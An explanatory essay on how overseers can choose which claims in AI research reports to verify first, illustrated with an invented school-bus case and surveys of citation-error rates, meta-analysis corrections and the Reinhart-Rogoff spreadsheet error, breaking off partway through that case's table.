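# Which claims in AI output to verify first: finding the ones the conclusion depends on

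## What is a load-bearing claim, and why can a reader not check everything?

In an AI research report, a language model answers a question and supports the answer with factual claims. The report often comes from a research agent, a system that searches, reads or runs experiments over many steps before it writes. Research agents write faster than people can check, so the overseer, the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on the report, has to choose which claims to verify and in what order. This choice is called triage, and its main aim is to find the load-bearing claims, those that, if false, would overturn or greatly weaken the conclusion.

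Take an invented case. A school district asks a research agent whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and gets this answer:

> The district runs 40 diesel school buses with an average age of 13 years. A new diesel bus costs $150,000 and a new electric one $350,000. The state grants $120,000 towards each electric bus, and districts can apply until 31 March 2027. An electric bus saves $6,000 in fuel and $4,000 in maintenance each year. Both kinds of bus last 12 years. The first electric school bus in the state entered service in 2015. Diesel exhaust aggravates asthma in children. Drivers in the neighbouring district prefer electric buses. I recommend replacing all 40 buses with electric ones, which will cost the district less over their lifetime.

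A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and can be checked separately. The sentence about prices therefore counts as two claims, and the answer contains twelve claims plus a conclusion. The conclusion depends on a short calculation. An electric bus costs $200,000 more than a diesel one, and the grant reduces the difference to $80,000. Each electric bus saves $10,000 a year, or $120,000 over 12 years. The district therefore saves a net $40,000 per bus, or $1.6 million on all 40.

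If the first electric bus in the state actually entered service in 2017, the agent's date is wrong, but the recommendation doesn't change because the date isn't used in the calculation. But if the grant is $12,000 and the agent added a zero, each electric bus costs $188,000 more than a diesel one and still saves only $120,000. The district would then lose $68,000 per bus, about $2.7 million in all, and should keep buying diesel.

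Whether a claim is a date or a dollar amount doesn't determine how much the conclusion depends on it. If the application deadline has already passed, there is no grant at all, whereas halving the size of the fleet only halves the gain. Which claims are load-bearing also depends on the conclusion. This one is about cost, so it doesn't depend on the asthma claim. If the school board wanted electric buses to protect children's lungs, the conclusion would depend mostly on the asthma claim and hardly at all on the maintenance saving.

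The weakest point of an argument may also be something it leaves out. The answer about the buses doesn't mention chargers. If they cost more than $40,000 per bus, the gain disappears, and an overseer could verify all twelve claims without noticing the omission.

Three quantities bear on whether a claim is worth checking. Dependence is how much the probability of the conclusion falls when the claim turns out false. Error probability is the chance, before anyone checks, that the claim is false or misstates its source. The cost of checking is the time, money and expertise it takes to find out. For five of the claims about the buses they might look like this:

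| Claim | Dependence | Error probability | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| First electric bus in 2015 | None | High: an obscure local fact | An hour in newspaper archives |
| Diesel bus costs $150,000 | High: below $110,000, diesel is cheaper | Very low: the district bought one last year | A minute with the invoice |
| Grant of $120,000 | High: below $80,000, diesel is cheaper | Moderate | Ten minutes on the state's website |
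| Fuel saving of $6,000 a year | High: below about $2,700, diesel is cheaper | Moderate | A trial lasting a school year |
| Buses last 12 years | High: below 8 years, diesel is cheaper | Hard to say for electric buses | Years of waiting, or an engineer's estimate |

The grant figure is the one to check first because it matters to the conclusion, could easily be wrong and takes only ten minutes to look up. An overseer has to consider all three factors to see this. One who checks whatever looks doubtful will spend an hour in the archives on a date that is unimportant. One who checks whatever the sum depends on will do better, but may start with the diesel price, which is nearly certain, or with a fuel trial that ends after the grant programme has closed.

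### Three questions about one claim

"Checking" a claim can mean several things. If the agent's answer links the grant figure to a page of the state energy office, an overseer can check whether the page exists, whether it supports the figure, and whether the figure is correct.

The answers to these three questions can easily differ. The page may exist but give $120,000 as the maximum for a handful of poor districts. Or it may promise $120,000 to everyone but be two years out of date, because the legislature has since cut the programme. Each question usually takes more work to answer than the one before. You can click the link to see whether the page exists and read the page to see whether it supports the claim, but finding out whether the claim is true takes a phone call or some independent evidence. A failed check doesn't necessarily make the claim false, since a true claim can have a dead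 link. AI reports go wrong on all three questions, at quite different rates.

Different claims need different checks. Stoyanov and Ilieva (2026), in *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research*, list bibliographic, mathematical, computational, empirical and interpretive ones. In their framework, each claim carries a yes-or-no mark for verification. A "yes" means only that a human has completed the required examination, which does not guarantee that the claim is true. For example, someone who has opened every link in a report can honestly say that they checked the references, but they have established only that the sources exist.

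Stoyanov and Ilieva prioritise to some extent, asking for fuller documentation of central claims and inferences than of routine help with wording. But their basic condition is that nobody should present any claim as warranted until it has been fully verified. That seems right for researchers who put their names to a paper. An overseer who receives forty pages on Monday and must decide on Tuesday can meet that condition only by refusing to vouch for most of the document, and still needs to know which claims to check first. The framework is conceptual and doesn't estimate how much work complete verification would take.

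### Why checking is scarce

An overseer could check the bus report in an afternoon, except for the fuel trial and the lifetime of the buses, but checking becomes harder as the volume of output grows. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that the cost of generating one more hypothesis is approaching zero, while the cost of testing it physically will probably stay the same without heavy investment in scientific infrastructure. Automating the ideas then just moves the backlog to the laboratory. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

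There is some evidence that this shift has already begun. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined data from about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. About 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck shifts towards physical experimentation and validation.

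The survey also covered checking directly. In an interview with Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Codreanu said that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three quarters. (Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, gives the first figure as 88%. One of the two numbers is slightly off, and nothing depends on it.)

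These are people's own estimates, and most of the researchers behind them work for Google, which sells AI. Hall adds that the scientists came from online panels, which may contain too many frequent AI users. A bigger limitation for triage is that hours spent checking don't show whether people checked the right claims. Still, the direction is plausible. Codreanu told Gamble that the need for checking will not disappear as models improve, at least in the short and medium term, because clinical testing, replication and expert judgment are central to the scientific method. The burden also varies by field. A mathematician can test a proof against formal rules, while a biologist with a predicted protein function has to build the protein and try it in a living system. Health and life scientists reported spending the highest share of their saved time on validation.

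Office workers also report spending much of the time AI saves them on checking and fixing its output. Workday, which sells software to the employers it is advising, surveyed 3,200 employees in November 2025. According to Quartz, they lost roughly 37% of the time AI saved them to correcting, clarifying or rewriting its output. Workday's *Measuring the Real Value of AI* puts the loss at a week and a half per employee per year. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* covers another survey, by Paul Leonardi of UC Santa Barbara and co-authors, in which AI saved workers about 11 hours a week but they spent more than six hours "botsitting" (checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts). Both figures mix checking with repair, so the time spent on checking alone must be lower. In Semafor's *Time well spent?* (2026), the journalist describes asking AI to put data in a table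 and then having to confirm every cell.

Few people can keep checking every cell for long. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. The scientists came back to ask for clarification, a check or a revision after about one request in three. They may also have checked other answers without telling ChatGPT, for example by rereading a paper or rerunning an analysis. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise. That looks like a rough form of triage, although a harder request isn't necessarily one where more depends on the answer.

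### What references do to trust

A reader who is short of time has to judge by appearances, and a reference is one of the most familiar signs that somebody has already checked a claim. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how references affect readers' trust. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. They randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. One group saw the plain AI answer, and another saw the same text with clickable references. The other four each saw a different version of the text: formatted as an ordinary search result, with coloured marks for certain and uncertain passages, with a note on how many users had found it helpful, or after an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated each answer on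 a seven-point scale for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121, which are small increases on a seven-point scale. Both were statistically significant, but by a narrower margin in a stricter test (p = 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing). In that test, Li and Aral shuffled the group assignments at random to see how often chance would produce gaps that large.

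More worryingly, bad references did not measurably reduce trust. For seven of the questions, Li and Aral made a second version of the answer in which they replaced one link with a broken or irrelevant one. Participants in the references group saw this version for some questions and the sound version for others. Their trust was 0.021 points lower with the bad link, too little to distinguish from zero. They spent about six seconds longer on each question than the group without references and clicked slightly more, so they did not ignore the references altogether. But even on the first question, where participants took the most time, Li and Aral found no sign that participants noticed a bad link.

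Two of Google's answers were already wrong without any tampering. The one on government policy to fight inflation included raising public spending and cutting taxes, and cited an article about how governments fight *deflation*. The advice was backwards and the article did not support it, but a reader who only checked that the article existed would have been satisfied. The vaccine answer restricted a booster given every ten years to people aged 19 to 26, but its source recommends it for a much wider range of ages. Li and Aral had to leave both questions out of their comparison of good and bad links because they had no sound version of either answer to compare with.

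It is unclear how far this applies to an overseer with money or patients at stake. Participants received a flat $2.40 for a session that averaged under 14 minutes, and they faced no consequences for being wrong. I expect a school board about to spend $14 million on buses to check more carefully. Each doctored answer also contained only one bad link.

Even so, the experiment gives readers a reason to distrust their own sense of which claims are safe, since worthless references raised trust about as much as good ones.

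Marking the doubtful passages in colour did not obviously help either. It lowered trust by 0.157 points, and participants who saw the marks spent about five seconds less on each question than those who saw the plain answer. They may have discounted the whole answer instead of checking the marked passages.

An overseer who doesn't have time to check every claim in a long report therefore has to decide how to rank them. This is difficult because the most important claims, the ones most likely to be wrong and the ones easiest to check are often different. The overseer also has to decide who or what can do the ranking, which could be the overseer, an outside expert, the model that wrote the report, or some other software.

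## How often do scientific citations misstate their sources?

To rank claims, an overseer needs some idea of how likely each one is to be wrong. Researchers have forty years of measurements of one kind of mistake, the quotation error, in papers by human scientists. A quotation error is a statement that misrepresents the source it cites, whether or not it uses the source's words. An example is the statement that a drug lowers blood pressure, citing a trial that measured only heart rate. A misspelled name or a wrong page number is only a citation error. Research agents take many of their claims from scientific papers and can repeat the errors in them. The human error rate is also an obvious standard for judging an AI report.

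### How researchers count quotation errors

To measure how often citations misstate their sources, researchers choose some journals, draw a random sample of statements with references, and find each cited source. In the better studies, two people independently read the source and decide whether it supports the statement, then calculate how often they agreed and settle disagreements by discussion.

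Most researchers distinguish major errors, where the source doesn't support the statement at all, from minor ones, which don't change the main point. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, give an example of each from De Lacey and colleagues, who studied leading medical journals in 1985. The major error was a statement that people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, have an intact immediate memory span. The cited sources contained nothing about the syndrome. The minor error was a reference to 42 patients, when the original paper had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

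*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts quotation errors into nine categories. Some are easy to see once the source is open, such as a wrong number or a reversed finding. Others take more thought to spot, such as stretching a result about Twitter to all social media or citing a source that supports only half of the sentence. The errors in the paper's collection are deliberate distortions of correct citations, so their frequencies don't show how common each category is in practice.

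### Error rates in medicine

Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering 32,074 quotations, which had appeared in medical texts between 1984 and 2022. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong, about one in six, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.1% to 20.0%. Major errors make up 8.0% of quotations and minor errors 7.8%. The total also includes secondary quotations, where authors cite a review, for example, instead of the original study. (The parts don't add up exactly because not every study reported all of them.)

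The error rate has not improved in forty years, although researchers have complained about it throughout. Journals with a higher impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, had somewhat fewer errors, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so a journal's prestige is little help in judging whether its citations are accurate.

The confidence interval is fairly narrow because it describes the average of many studies. Individual studies differ far more, so Baethge and Jergas also give a prediction interval, the range in which they would expect a new study's result to fall 95% of the time. It runs from 5% to 46% of quotations for all errors and from 2% to 26% for major errors. For a single medical paper, 17% is a starting point that an overseer can revise after checking a few references.

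Ten years earlier, the same two researchers had published a much higher estimate of 25.4%, based on 28 studies (Jergas and Baethge, 2015, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*). Most of the difference comes from dividing errors by the number of references instead of the number of statements they support, since authors often cite the same reference more than once. For example, if 100 references support 156 statements and 25 of those statements are wrong, there are 25 errors per 100 references, but only 16% of the statements are wrong. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, found the same effect across 15 studies, with 0.241 errors per reference but only 14.5% of quotations wrong.

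For their new analysis, Baethge and Jergas wanted to count quotations in every study, but 22 of the 46 studies gave only the number of references. For these, they estimated the number of quotations by multiplying the number of references by 1.56, the average number of quotations per reference in the studies that reported both. When they did the same for the 28 older studies, the old estimate fell from 25.4% to 17.0%.

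This correction is right only if the original checkers looked at every quotation of each reference. If they looked at one quotation per reference, they checked 100 statements in the example above, and a quarter of those were wrong. The correction may go too far, since the 22 corrected studies average 12.7% and the other 24 average 21.5%. Without the correction, the 22 studies would average just under 20%, close to the rest. Baethge and Jergas take the gap as a sign that their estimate is cautious. The true average for medicine may be nearer to one in five than one in six.

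### Error rates in other fields

Citation errors are common outside medicine too. Smith and Cumberledge (2020), in *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals*, checked 250 random citations from five of the most prestigious science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and found a total error rate of 25%. According to Times Higher Education, the source did not substantiate the statement in 8.5% of the citations and only partly substantiated it in 3.6%. The largest group, 12.9%, were statements that no outside source could have substantiated. For example, some authors wrote only that they had used the same methods as another team. The other team's paper can't show whether they followed those methods in every detail. That is a fair complaint about scientific writing, but such a citation doesn't misrepresent its source. Without this group, the error rate is about 12%.

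Cumberledge later examined citations in five leading history journals with Smith and another colleague. The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate* gives the error rate as 24.27%. The researchers thought this figure was probably too low because history's citation style makes some references hard to check.

Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025), in *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, collected citations from open-access journals in many disciplines and asked each cited author about one paragraph that referred to the author's article. Of the 2,648 who replied, 62.4% said that their article fully supported the statement citing it, 29.5% that it partially did, 6.5% that it was unrelated, and 1.6% that it contradicted the statement. 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. That share ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental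 sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but the differences between disciplines were small enough to be due to chance.

Wakeling and colleagues sent almost 128,000 invitations, but only about 2% of the invited authors replied. The researchers attribute much of the low response to spam filters. Authors with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would make the error rate look too high.

Citations in documents written to persuade can be considerably less accurate than those in journal articles. In *Citation Accuracy in the Make America Healthy Again Report (MAHA)*, Marcus, Monaghan and colleagues checked all 154 citations of peer-reviewed empirical studies in a US government report on children's health. They rated 48.7% accurate, 31.2% partially accurate and 20.1% inaccurate. For instance, the report stated that removing the tonsils and adenoids of children with sleep apnoea brought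 no benefit in trials, but the trial it cited had found improvements in sleep, symptoms and behaviour. For comparison, Marcus and colleagues note that an earlier team had rated 81.2% of citations in major psychology journals as accurate. In their own review of briefs that the American Psychological Association had submitted to courts, they found that 20.3% of citations were partially accurate and 6.9% inaccurate.

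| Documents | Sample | Any error | Serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical texts (Baethge and Jergas) | 32,074 quotations | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| General science journals (Smith and Cumberledge) | 250 citations | 25% | 8.5% (unsubstantiated) |
| Open-access journals, judged by cited authors (Wakeling and colleagues) | 2,648 citations | 16.6% | 8.1% (unrelated or contradicted) |
| Psychologists' court briefs (Marcus and colleagues) | 16 briefs | 27.2% | 6.9% |
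| MAHA report (Marcus and colleagues) | 154 citations | 51.3% | 20.1% |

In the four rows other than the MAHA report, the rate of serious errors varies much less than the total error rate. It stays between 7% and 9%, even though the researchers used different definitions and judges. Some of that agreement must be luck, because individual medical studies have reported major error rates from 2% to 55%. Still, one serious error in about twelve citations is a reasonable first guess for a scholarly text if you know nothing else about it.

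### Why scientists misquote each other

Some authors cite work they have barely read. Several of the scientists who answered Wakeling and colleagues suspected other researchers of citing from the abstract or even the title. One thought a paper had cited theirs only because its title contained the word "transporter". Wakeling and colleagues also describe a study of citations to a commentary that criticised a popular scale for rating medical studies. In 98% of the indirect quotations, the citing authors presented the commentary as support for the scale.

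Morán, Romero-Moreno and colleagues (2021), in *Quotation Accuracy of Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Protocols on Acupuncture*, found a particularly clear case. A protocol is a plan for a review that researchers publish before doing the work, so it has no results. Morán and colleagues looked up papers that cited such protocols and judged 38 quotations to be wrong. In 37 of them, the authors had treated the plan as a finished review. One team wrote that a recent meta-analysis had found acupuncture beneficial for arthritis of the knee, and cited a protocol. (Morán and colleagues give the error rate as 31.4% of 121 quotations, but they also list 109 correct and 18 unverifiable ones, so the percentage is unreliable.)

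Authors also copy references from other papers. When many reference lists contain the same odd misprint, some authors probably copied it. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a check of 148 papers that cited both a renowned book and a work whose title the book had got wrong. Of these, 34 (23%) repeated the mistake. Simkin and Roychowdhury had earlier modelled how misprints spread through physics papers and estimated that scientists copy 70–90% of their citations from other reference lists. As Jergas and Baethge point out, someone who copies a reference may still have read the paper, so the share of unread citations could be much lower.

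Copying can spread distorted content as well as misprints. *Theory of citing* describes a passage by Ortega that Cole and Cole quoted inaccurately. Of seven later papers that quoted the passage and also cited Cole and Cole, six contained all the same distortions.

Relying on another paper's account of a source seems to make citations only slightly less accurate on average. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, used a language model to score how closely a citing sentence matches the best-fitting sentence in its source, from 1 for completely different claims to 5 for identical ones. From 13 million pairs of sentences, they selected about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same claim and matched in year and field. One paper in each pair cited only the original, and the other also cited an intermediate paper that had itself cited the original. The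 second group scored 0.06 lower. Scores were also lower when the intermediate paper matched the original poorly, as one would expect if distortions pass from paper to paper.

A drop of 0.06 on a five-point scale is tiny. The scale is also crude, since a loose but fair summary can get a low score, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure miscitation directly. Their results are therefore more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for estimating how many there are. Scores were higher when scientists cited their own work, recent work, work in their own field and papers that are free to read. All else equal, there is more reason to doubt a citation of an old, paywalled paper from another field.

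A common way to misstate a source is to leave out a qualification. One author in the survey by Wakeling and colleagues had shown that certain immune cells clear debris in the young, and the citing authors dropped the age limit. Another had described a strong correlation, which the citing authors presented as a cause. The MAHA report cited a study of the meat industry as evidence that food-safety rules burden small producers, without mentioning that the study was about Romania. Each of these claims is close to something in the source, so a reader who only glances at the source may accept it.

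*Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) reports a miscitation rate of 44.8% in a review of more than 1,400 papers, and attributes part of the problem to ordinary failures of memory. People confuse one source with another, remember the gist of a finding but forget its details, and come to believe what they have often read. Even a careful author can make all three mistakes when citing a paper they read two years ago. Baethge and Jergas add that authors sometimes move text during revision and forget to update the references.

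Few of these errors get corrected. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46.4% of the cited authors had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing about it. Only 11.3% had taken action, usually by writing to the citing authors. Scientists benefit from being cited, even wrongly, and some who complained to editors got no response.

In the same survey, 83.2% of authors found a citation appropriate when it concerned a central element of the cited article, compared with 52.8% for minor elements and 38.7% for background elements. A checker with time for only a few references could therefore start with statements that have little to do with the cited paper's main finding, which is often clear from the title and abstract.

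### Are the raters too strict?

If the raters are too strict, the true rates of misstatement are lower. The usual reply is that independent raters mostly agree. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Seven of the medical studies reported kappa, with an average of 0.73.

For example, suppose that two raters each mark 17% of statements as wrong. They would agree on 72% of statements by chance, because both approve most statements. With a kappa of 0.73, they agree on about 92%. That is good agreement, but each rater still approves about 22% of the statements that the other marked as wrong.

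The 7.8% figure for minor errors is much less certain than the figure for major errors. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that calculated kappa separately for minor errors, and it was 0.26. If two raters each find a minor error in a tenth of statements, a kappa of 0.26 means that each also finds only about a third of the errors the other found. The 7.8% therefore depends heavily on who did the rating.

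Two raters can agree and both be too strict, but there are signs that raters tend to be lenient. In an earlier study, Baethge and a co-author looked at sentences such as "for a long time psychiatrists have debated" some question. Strictly, such a sentence needs a source on the history of the debate, but they accepted any paper that took part in it. Jergas and Baethge believe that most other researchers were similarly lenient. When two of the MAHA raters couldn't agree, they chose the milder rating.

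Cited authors can also judge citations, and they know best what they meant. About 24% of them thought the citation oversimplified their article, but 44% of that group still called it appropriate. Although cited authors seem lenient, they rejected about as many citations as the raters in medicine did.

Baethge and Jergas also tried other statistical methods, which changed their estimates by between −0.1 and +1.3 percentage points. Allowing for studies that might have gone unpublished raised the total to 18.7%. These checks show that the result isn't just a product of how Baethge and Jergas averaged the studies. They can't be used to tell how strict the raters were, because a standard that all raters shared would affect every version of the calculation equally.

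The measured error rate depends partly on whether secondary quotations count as errors. Someone who cites a good review instead of the original trial has broken a rule of scholarship, but the statement may still be true. When Jergas and Baethge excluded such cases in 2015, their total error rate fell from 25.4% to 21.5%.

Dvoskin, Krauss and DeMatteo (2025), in *Citation accuracy, misinformation, and harmless error*, dispute how Marcus and colleagues rated the court briefs and argue that most of the inaccurate citations probably had little effect on the courts' decisions. An error rate can't show whether they are right about the effect, because it gives every statement the same weight. By the 2015 estimate, an article with 50 references contains about six that don't support its claims at all. All six might be in the introduction, where authors cite earlier work partly out of courtesy, or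 one might be the only evidence for the recommended dose. Baethge and Jergas concede that there is little firm evidence on the consequences, apart from a 2020 study in which Baethge rated how much each wrong quotation mattered to its paper.

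## How often does an error change the conclusion?

In *Importance, Errors, and Patterns of Quotations to Psychiatric Original Articles*, Baethge (2020) rated quotations on how accurately they represented their source and how much they mattered to the citing paper's message. The aim was to find out whether quotation errors affect the claims that matter most.

Baethge took 72 articles from five German-language psychiatry journals and found 235 quotations of them from the next two calendar years. About 20% of the quotations were of high importance, 76% of medium importance and 4% of low importance. Major errors affected 22% and minor errors another 19%. Baethge found no sign that importance and accuracy were related, so authors apparently took no more care over the sources they relied on most.

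Baethge calls this an exploratory case study that others need to repeat, and it is too small to settle the question. Only about 47 quotations were of high importance. If 10 contained a major error, the true rate for important quotations could be from about 12% to 35%, so authors may check their key sources much better than their other sources, or worse. The importance ratings are also one researcher's judgment of what each quotation contributed. Because the scale puts 96% of quotations at medium or high, it doesn't sharply separate the claims a conclusion depends on from the others.

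Still, the figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a paper has 40 quotations, that 8% of them contain major errors (the average for medicine), and that 20% are of high importance. You would expect 3.2 major errors, with 0.64 of them in the eight important quotations if importance and accuracy are independent. The chance that at least one of those eight contains a major error is 1 − 0.92⁸, or about 49%. At Baethge's own error rate of 22%, it is 86%. An overseer who checks only those eight quotations does a fifth of the work and will probably miss most of the major errors but catch those in the important quotations.

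A wrong quotation doesn't always make the conclusion wrong, so a 49% chance is less alarming than it sounds. The claim may be true even though the cited source doesn't support it, or the paper may have other evidence for the same point. To find out how often an error changes the answer, someone has to correct the error and work out the answer again.

### Recalculating medical evidence

An error's effect on the conclusion is easiest to measure in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one weighted average. Anyone with the data can correct a wrong number and repeat the calculation.

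*Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared the figures in 829 meta-analyses of treatment side effects with the original trial reports. The figures didn't match for 17.0% of the 10,386 trials, and 554 of the meta-analyses (66.8%) contained at least one error. In one meta-analysis, the reviewers had entered 482 cases of heart failure for a trial that reported 68. The 482 were patients who had stopped treatment because of toxic effects.

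Correcting the errors seldom changed the answer. When Xu, Yu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses, the effect changed direction in 10 (3.5%), so that a treatment that had seemed to increase a side effect now seemed to reduce it, or the reverse. In 19 (6.6%), the result gained or lost statistical significance, the usual standard for ruling out chance. The size of the effect changed by at least half in 13.

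These 288 are the meta-analyses whose errors could be corrected. Xu, Yu and colleagues left out the 275 without errors and another 266 with at least one untraceable figure. In one of the 266, the reviewers had entered 9 and 17 cases of heart failure for the two groups in a trial, but the trial reported only 14 heart problems of any kind, and nobody can tell what the right numbers would be. The percentages therefore describe only meta-analyses known to contain an error. If they held for all 554 faulty meta-analyses, correction would change the direction of the result in about 2% of the full 829 and its significance in about 4%. The true figures could be higher, because reviewers who entered untraceable numbers may have made other mistakes too.

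An estimated effect can also change direction without changing the conclusion. Xu, Yu and colleagues give two examples where correction moved a ratio from 0.92 to 1.11 and from 1.14 to 0.94. A ratio of 1 means the treatment makes no difference, and none of these four results was statistically significant. A careful reader would have concluded both before and after correction that the evidence showed no clear effect. Some of the changes in significance were more serious. In one meta-analysis, the treatment appeared to multiply the odds of a side effect by 3.82 before correction and by 0.93 afterward.

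Removing whole trials from a meta-analysis changes its conclusion more often than correcting numbers does. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses after removing retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4%, its statistical significance in 16.0%, and both in 3.9%. Many of the reviewers could have avoided the problem with a quick search, since 38% of the reviews were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted.

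The 16.0% is best understood as a measure of how often a medical conclusion depends on one or two particular trials, which typically made up a sixth of the trials in the meta-analysis. It is not the share of conclusions that false data had distorted. Removing any trial from a meta-analysis leaves less evidence, and a result can lose significance for that reason alone. Journals retract trials for many reasons, and the results changed about as often when the reason had nothing to do with the data (16.0%) as when it did (15.7%). In 5% of the meta-analyses that Xu, Fan and colleagues identified, every trial had been retracted. They seem to count these as changes too, although no trials were left to produce a result.

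A meta-analysis can change without changing the medical advice that cites it. Xu, Fan and colleagues found 157 guideline documents that drew on reviews whose results were badly affected by retracted trials. One of these reviews had compared two drugs for nausea after surgery, using 19 trials. With all 19, patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick than patients on granisetron. Only three trials remained after the retractions, and they showed no clear difference. But the guideline that cited the review didn't use this comparison, so its advice didn't depend on the result that changed.

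Both of these large studies looked for one kind of fault, whereas Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, repeated most of the process for ten reviews of medical treatments. Two experienced researchers chose which studies qualified, copied out the data and calculated the result, all without seeing the original answer. In eight of the ten cases, their estimate or its margin of error differed from the original by more than 10%. Only one result differed in direction or significance, because the replicators had wrongly left out a study. After the team compared its work with the original reviews and fixed its own mistakes, five results still differed by more than 10%, but none differed in direction or significance.

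Ten reviews is a very small sample, and a true rate as high as 28% would be compatible with finding none. Hamilton and colleagues also selected well-documented reviews, which are probably better than average. They then tried two other changes, leaving out some unreliable estimates in one review and adding a study with incomplete data to another. One result lost its significance and the other reversed direction. These changes to which evidence was included had more effect than all the copying errors in the ten reviews.

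Hamilton and colleagues describe an older study that fits this pattern. Ford and colleagues redid 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome, and statistical significance changed in four of them. The original reviewers had made 80 errors in copying data, but they had also missed 22 eligible trials and included 35 ineligible ones.

| Study | What was corrected | Meta-analyses | Direction changed | Significance changed |
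|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Yu and colleagues | Wrong numbers | 288 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Xu, Fan and colleagues | Retracted trials | 3,902 | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Choice of studies, numbers and calculations | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Ford and colleagues, as reported by Hamilton and colleagues | Choice of studies, numbers and calculations | 16 | Not given | 25% |

These rates are probably lower than for an ordinary written argument. A meta-analysis is an average, so if one of ten trials has a mistake, the other nine dilute it. The calculation about the school buses uses each number once, so if the grant is wrong by a factor of ten, none of the other figures offsets the error.

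### What authors say about their own errors

Authors who correct a published paper rarely acknowledge that its conclusion has changed. *Correction notices in psychology* (Heyman and Maerten, 2020) covers 214 corrections that three psychology journals published between 2010 and 2018. Many dealt with trivial matters such as misspelled names, but 65 changed some of the results. Authors acknowledged a different conclusion in 3 of those 65, wrote that the conclusion still held in 33, and didn't comment on it in 29.

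Taken at face value, this means that fewer than one in twenty errors in the results affected the conclusion. But Heyman and Maerten excluded retractions, and a journal may well retract a paper whose conclusion no longer holds instead of correcting it. Some of the statements that the conclusion was unaffected are also very weak evidence. *Frontiers in Psychology* gives authors a correction template saying that the error "does not change the scientific conclusions of the article in any way", which they have to delete if it isn't true. Of the 16 corrections in that journal that changed results, 14 stated that the conclusions were unaffected.

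Heyman and Maerten therefore compared the old and new results themselves. Among 476 results that bore on a paper's main findings, the correction weakened the original conclusion in 151 cases and strengthened it in 73. They couldn't tell in the other 252. Because a few papers contributed many results, they also weighted each paper equally, which lowered the ratio of weakened to strengthened conclusions from about 2 to 1.6. Their judgments are rough. They initially agreed on every aspect of a result only 38% of the time, partly because one had sometimes overlooked a result that the other had rated.

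Purely accidental errors should help a conclusion about as often as they harm it. That is what happened in the medical meta-analyses, where correction made ten results significant and nine non-significant. The imbalance in psychology may have arisen because researchers look harder for mistakes when a result disappoints them, as Heyman and Maerten suggest. Errors that favour the conclusion are then more likely to survive until publication. The two raters may also have been biased, since they knew which result was the original.

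### Reinhart and Rogoff's growth figures

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper on public debt and economic growth in 20 rich countries from 1946 to 2009. In years when a country's debt was below 90% of its annual output, its economy grew by about 3% to 4% on average. Above 90%, it shrank by 0.1% on average. Supporters of spending cuts widely cited this result. In the budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013, it was the only evidence cited on how high debt affects growth.

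In *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) obtained the working spreadsheet and recalculated average growth for high-debt countries as 2.2%. They traced the difference from the original figure to three main causes.

The first error was in a spreadsheet formula, which averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49 and so left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Reinhart and Rogoff also excluded the years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without explaining why, but kept the same years for the United States. Finally, they averaged each country's high-debt years before averaging the countries, so the United Kingdom's 19 years of high debt counted no more than a single year in New Zealand. Herndon and colleagues gave every year the same weight.

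They then calculated the average with each problem alone and in combination:

| Problems included | Average growth with debt above 90% |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Formula mistake | 1.9% |
| Omitted years | 1.9% |
| Weighting by country | 1.9% |
| Formula mistake and omitted years | 1.7% |
| Formula mistake and weighting by country | 1.4% |
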